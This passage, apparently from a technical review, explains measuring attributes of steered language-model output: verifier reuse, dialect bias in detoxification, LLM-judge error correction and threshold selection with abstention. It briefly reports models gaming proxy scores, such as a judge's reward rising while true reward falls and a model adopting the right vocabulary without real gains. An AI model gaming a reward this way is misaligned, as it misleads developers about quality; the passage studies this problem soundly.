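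A developer can avoid the independence assumption by multiplying the probability that a reply is polite by the probability that it is helpful given that it is polite. The claim-by-claim scores for factual accuracy described earlier work this way. The developer can also train a single verifier to predict whether a reply has both attributes. Either way, the developer needs texts that people have labelled for both attributes, and new labels whenever the combination of attributes changes.

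## Measuring the attribute in the output and limiting the risk of missing it

After steering a language model, a developer needs to know how often the output has the attribute. The quickest check is to run the verifier that steered the model on the finished texts. Ahmed and colleagues did this with SConE, reasoning that the verifier "can be interpreted as the ground truth measure" of the attribute because it steers the generation.

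### Scoring the output with the verifier that steered it

This is a reasonable way to compare sampling methods. SConE and best-of-N are both used to find text that the same RoBERTa classifier scores as non-toxic, so the classifier's scores show which method finds it more often. But a higher score isn't always better. The soft posterior has a specific average score (0.64 for the complaint replies), and a sampler whose average is above or below that isn't matching the posterior.

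The scores are much less informative about how toxic readers would find the text. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 unsteered replies are toxic. The classifier flags 80 of them, misses 20 sarcastic ones and never flags a harmless reply. Steering by filtering out the flagged replies leaves 920, of which 20, or 2.2%, are toxic. The true toxicity rate has fallen from 10% to 2.2%, but the rate measured by the classifier has fallen from 8% to 0%, because the remaining toxic replies are the ones it missed the first time.

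Reusing the verifier to measure the output is safe when it is an exact checker, such as Lean for proofs, or when its scores are calibrated for each prompt and the method selects texts using only those scores. Some errors, such as a constant added to every score under best-of-N, make the reported level of the attribute wrong without making the text worse.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a prompt change that raised a model's score for matching the desired rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The gain was mostly illusory, because the model had adopted the right vocabulary but identified defects no more precisely than before.

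### Human ratings of detoxified models

It is better to evaluate the output with a separate classifier than with the one that steered it, and better still to have people rate it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a method that generated up to four continuations of each prompt and stopped at the first one a BERT classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. To avoid filtering and evaluating with the same model, they measured the results with the Perspective API, and they also used human ratings.

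As in TRACE's test, the measure was the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The filter reduced this share from 44% to 5% for non-toxic openings and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. Adding stricter training data and a gradient-based steering method lowered the shares to 1% and 8%.

They then had people rate 300 continuations from each setting, with at least three raters per continuation. High-scoring text had become rare, so they included extra examples of it and weighted the ratings to compensate. Average human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the text really had become less toxic. But when the most heavily detoxified models produced continuations that scored above 0.75, raters judged most of them not toxic. Removing those continuations too would have lowered the measured toxicity rate but done little for readers.

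This is to be expected as toxic text gets rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. When 5% of texts are toxic, about four in five flagged texts are toxic. If steering cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, that falls to fewer than three in ten.

A second classifier also gives less protection than it seems to. The BERT filter and Perspective were both trained on crowdworkers' ratings of online comments, so they may well miss the same insults and flag the same harmless words.

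### What systematic false positives do to the text

The false positives followed a pattern. When Welbl and colleagues trained a model on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of its continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces this kind of error to the training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately often in text labelled toxic. A classifier that learns these associations passes them on to any model it steers.

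Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Medium with several methods and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM, a gradient-based method, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. They also tested another method, GeDi, at different strengths. The model's perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest setting.

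A higher guidance exponent magnifies differences in the classifier's probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless reply a 0.95 probability of being non-toxic in White-aligned English and 0.6 in African-American English. The soft posterior, which uses an exponent of 1, cuts the relative probability of the African-American English version to 63% of what it was, while an exponent of 10 cuts it to 1%.

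Rescaling would cancel a penalty that applied equally to every continuation of a prompt, but continuations that change the dialect or the subject score higher, so steering favours them. Crowdworkers saw this when they compared the detoxified models' continuations with ordinary GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but every detoxified model tended to change the topic when given the first half of a tweet in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often for these prompts as for prompts in White-aligned English.

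Automatic scores can also exaggerate the differences between dialects. After the strictest data filtering, Perspective flagged a toxic continuation for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. When Welbl and colleagues had people rate 100 samples from each group, the average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

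Perplexity may not reveal the damage either. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, the model's loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n on a text of n tokens. If a biased verifier scores every text about actresses 0.01 and almost everything else near 1, texts about actresses become nearly 100 times rarer. Yet on a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by only 0.046, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. Counting how often each group appears in the output would expose the problem.

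### When a higher score means worse output

In more recent experiments, the gap between score and quality grew during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training Qwen3 8B, a language model, to solve short Python problems, with another language model judging its programs. Unit tests determined the true reward. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from training on the unit tests themselves. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's own reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the judge's scores would have kept training. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

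Gui and colleagues show that testing best-of-N with few candidates can't rule out failure with many. If a verifier is wrong only about the top fraction δ of its scores, the error can change the share of correct winners by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For a flaw in the top 0.1%, that limit is 1.6 percentage points with 16 candidates and 64 points with 1,024. A developer who plans to choose among 1,000 texts therefore has to test with about 1,000 candidates.

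They also turn this into a procedure in which the developer labels the candidates for half of the prompts and checks whether the highest-scoring ones are correct less often than average. If so, the developer caps N at the value that worked best on that half, then tests the cap on the other half. In their experiments, this check reliably predicted where a cap would help on new prompts, but the accuracy of the verifier's rankings predicted it about as well.

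Steering makes the verifier harder to test. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks with two requirements, such as giving the right answer to a mathematics problem and putting it in the right format. One verifier checks only the format. A developer monitors it by measuring how often it ranks a fully successful answer above a failed one. This statistic is called AUC, and a value of 0.5 is chance.

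If q is the share of failed answers that have the right format, then:

AUC = (1 − q) × (AUC against badly formatted answers) + q × (AUC against well-formatted wrong answers)

A perfect format checker scores 1 on the first part and 0.5 on the second, because it doesn't measure correctness. Its AUC is therefore 1 − q/2. After training on GSM8K, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, which would have lowered a perfect checker's AUC from 0.92 to 0.52. The real checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the checker still distinguished successful answers from badly formatted ones almost perfectly.

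Retraining the verifier on fresh outputs can make it worse, because those outputs contain almost no formatting failures to learn from. In a study on an ECG benchmark, this retraining made the verifier worse at recognising failures outside the current model's output, and more of the outputs it selected then violated the constraint. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented both problems.

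The developer of a polite chatbot should likewise keep a set of impolite, unsteered replies to test the verifier. But measuring how polite the steered replies are requires labels on the steered replies themselves.

### Correcting a measured rate with human labels

People can't read every output, but a few hundred labels can correct a judge's estimate. Suppose a language model judges 1,000 steered replies and approves 540 as polite. On replies that people have also labelled, the judge approves 90% of the polite ones (its sensitivity) and 30% of the impolite ones. If a share θ of the replies is polite, the judge should approve 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) of them. Setting this equal to 0.54 gives:

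θ = (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.40

So 40% of the replies are polite, not 54%. As a check, 90% of 400 polite replies plus 30% of 600 impolite ones is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, along with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Its main example uses the same error rates as above. At those rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above, so as a model improves past 75%, the raw figure understates its true rate by more.

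The interval can be wide. With 100 polite and 100 impolite labelled replies, the margin of error in the example is about 11 percentage points. A developer who ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen steered replies would get a margin of about 7 points.

Combining the human labels with the judge's verdicts gives a better estimate than using either alone. Suppose people find 41% of the 200 random replies polite. The judge approves 57% of those 200 but 54% of the other 1,000, which suggests that the labelled replies happened to be slightly more polite than the rest. A method called PPI++ adjusts the human figure by a fraction of that difference. With a fraction of one half, which is close to the best value here, the estimate is 41% + 0.5 × (54% − 57%) = 39.5%, with a margin of about 6 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that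 *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the 1978 correction.

The older correction is attractive because a developer can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of correct responses changes, provided the judge's error rates don't. Fiedler tested whether those error rates stay the same across the language models being judged, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The key quantity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts, which is 0.6 in the politeness example. On biology questions, one judge had a difference of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B.

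The formula divides by differences of this kind, so small ones amplify every mistake. In one comparison, reusing the judge's error rates from one model for the other gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was better. In simulations with a weak judge, reused rates could produce larger errors than the uncorrected judgements. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting how much its quality varies.

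When the verifier used for steering also judges the output, steering almost certainly changes its error rates. In the toxicity example, the classifier recognised 80% of toxic replies before filtering and none of those that remained afterwards. Correcting the reported 0% with the old error rates would still give 0%, but the true figure is 2.2%.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same failure in commercial software agents that handle transactions. In one batch, a language-model judge found no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. If a judge never flags a defect, no formula can recover the true defect rate from its verdicts. The developer needs people to read a random sample of the output, and the sample has to be large if failures are rare.

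### Choosing a threshold from labelled samples

Sometimes the failure rate has to be limited before the text is released. Emmenegger and colleagues do this by setting the verifier's strictness so that the average failure rate stays below a chosen limit, α. The attribute they check is factual accuracy, and a response fails if it contains even one false claim.

A response's score is the product of its claims' scores, so claims scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9 give 0.84. The method keeps only responses whose score is at least a threshold, τ. Long responses are less likely to pass, since ten claims at 0.95 give only 0.60.

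The model may never produce a passing response to some prompts, so the method adds an artificial response that declines to answer. This response has a fixed base probability β, always passes and never counts as a failure. If a share Z of the model's own responses pass, the probability of abstaining is β/(β + (1 − β)Z). With β = 0.1, that is 10% when all responses pass, 36% when a fifth pass and 100% when none do.

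To choose τ, the developer collects prompts, generates 20 responses to each, and labels each response as fully true or not. The table shows the calculation for one prompt, with β = 0.1.

| Threshold | Responses that pass | Of these, with a false claim | Chance of abstaining | Risk | Highest risk from here up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9 | 10% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 18% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
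| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 36% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 69% | 0 | 0 |

The risk is the probability of giving a response with a false claim. Each of the model's 20 responses has a base probability of 0.9/20 = 0.045. At a threshold of 0.5, three false responses pass, with a total probability of 0.135. Everything that passes, including the abstention, has a total probability of 0.55, so the risk is 0.135/0.55, about 0.25.

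Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases the risk, because it removes mostly true responses. The proof needs a curve that never rises, so the last column replaces each risk with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. The method then chooses the lowest threshold at which

(sum of the last column's values over n labelled prompts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next prompt. It makes little difference with hundreds of prompts, but with fewer than 19, no threshold can satisfy an α of 5%.

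### What the guarantee covers

The proof assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that the new prompt could equally well have occupied any position among the labelled ones. Suppose the developer knew the new prompt's risk curve and chose a threshold at which the average over all n + 1 curves was at most α. Since the new prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected risk would also be at most α. In practice the developer doesn't know that curve and substitutes the worst possible value, 1. The resulting threshold is at least as high, and raising the threshold never increases the risk, so the expected risk is still at most α.

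Exchangeability fails if users start asking about different subjects after release. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right and the language model stays the same. It requires the developer to generate 20 fresh responses to each new prompt and draw from those that pass, plus the abstention. If the developer samples in some other way from the model's full distribution, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of responses per labelled prompt grows.

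The guarantee holds on average over prompts and possible sets of labelled data, not for any one text or prompt. A service with an α of 10% might almost never make a mistake in biographies of famous people but make one in half of its biographies of obscure people. Abstentions also count as successes, so a service that abstains half the time can meet the 10% limit even if 20% of the answers it gives contain a false claim.

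### Biographies and mathematics problems

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 682 people and other entities, and on 500 problems from MATH. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the language model, GPT-4o to score the claims, and a β of 0.1. They averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset, each with 50 prompts for testing and the rest for choosing the threshold.

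The average factual accuracy met every target tested on both tasks, usually by a small margin. For targets below about 40% on biographies and 50% on mathematics, the unfiltered model was already accurate enough, so the threshold had no effect. The method still abstained 10% of the time at these targets.

These accuracy figures depend on labels from another language model, GPT-5.4, which judged the claims using a Wikipedia article or a reference solution. If such a labeller missed one in five of the responses that contain a false claim, and made no other errors, a measured failure rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 12.5%. Human labels on a sample would show how large the labeller's error is.

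The main comparison was with an earlier method by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, which deletes doubtful claims from a finished response. That method also met the targets, but on mathematics, deleting steps left many solutions incomplete once the target reached about 60%. The new method keeps or rejects whole solutions, and at stricter targets, the solutions it gave were more often complete.

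The new method did less well on biographies. GPT-5.4 rated the biographies it produced as more complete and helpful at high targets. But when abstentions were included, GPT-5.4 rated the earlier method higher, which usually still had some claims left after deleting the doubtful ones. The new method's biographies were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. For people the model has little information about, the new method can reduce the risk only by abstaining more often, and some of the answers it does give are still wrong.

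Reducing β makes forced abstentions rarer but weakens the fallback. Emmenegger and colleagues tested this by generating up to 50 responses per prompt until one passed. When they counted every prompt that used all 50 attempts as a failure, the method missed strict targets at very small β but met them at 0.1 and 0.2. When they abstained on those prompts instead, it met the targets at every β they tried.

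### Why the scores need no calibration

The method sets the threshold from observed failures, so a product of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance that the answer is fully true. Squaring every score would only square the threshold. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the method would raise the threshold until almost nothing passed, and it would abstain nearly every time. A bad verifier therefore leads to fewer useful answers rather than lower accuracy. Consistent with this, the method still met its targets when GPT-4o's token probabilities replaced its stated confidence, and when a smaller language model was used with a smaller scorer.

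Like any cut-off, the method ignores differences among the responses that pass and discards good responses that fail. Fadeeva and colleagues instead use their product of step scores as a soft weight. Their method doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the answer is wrong, but it doesn't need an abstention option or new labels whenever the language model changes.

A developer may not have to choose, because the proof for a fixed number of responses doesn't depend on a cut-off. The developer could weight each response by its product raised to the guidance exponent, γ, and use the same procedure to choose γ instead of τ from the labelled prompts. If every response scores below 1, raising γ shifts probability to the abstention until the risk approaches 0, so some γ meets any target for which there are enough prompts. Emmenegger and colleagues tested only cut-offs, so it is unknown how many more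 useful answers the weighting would give.
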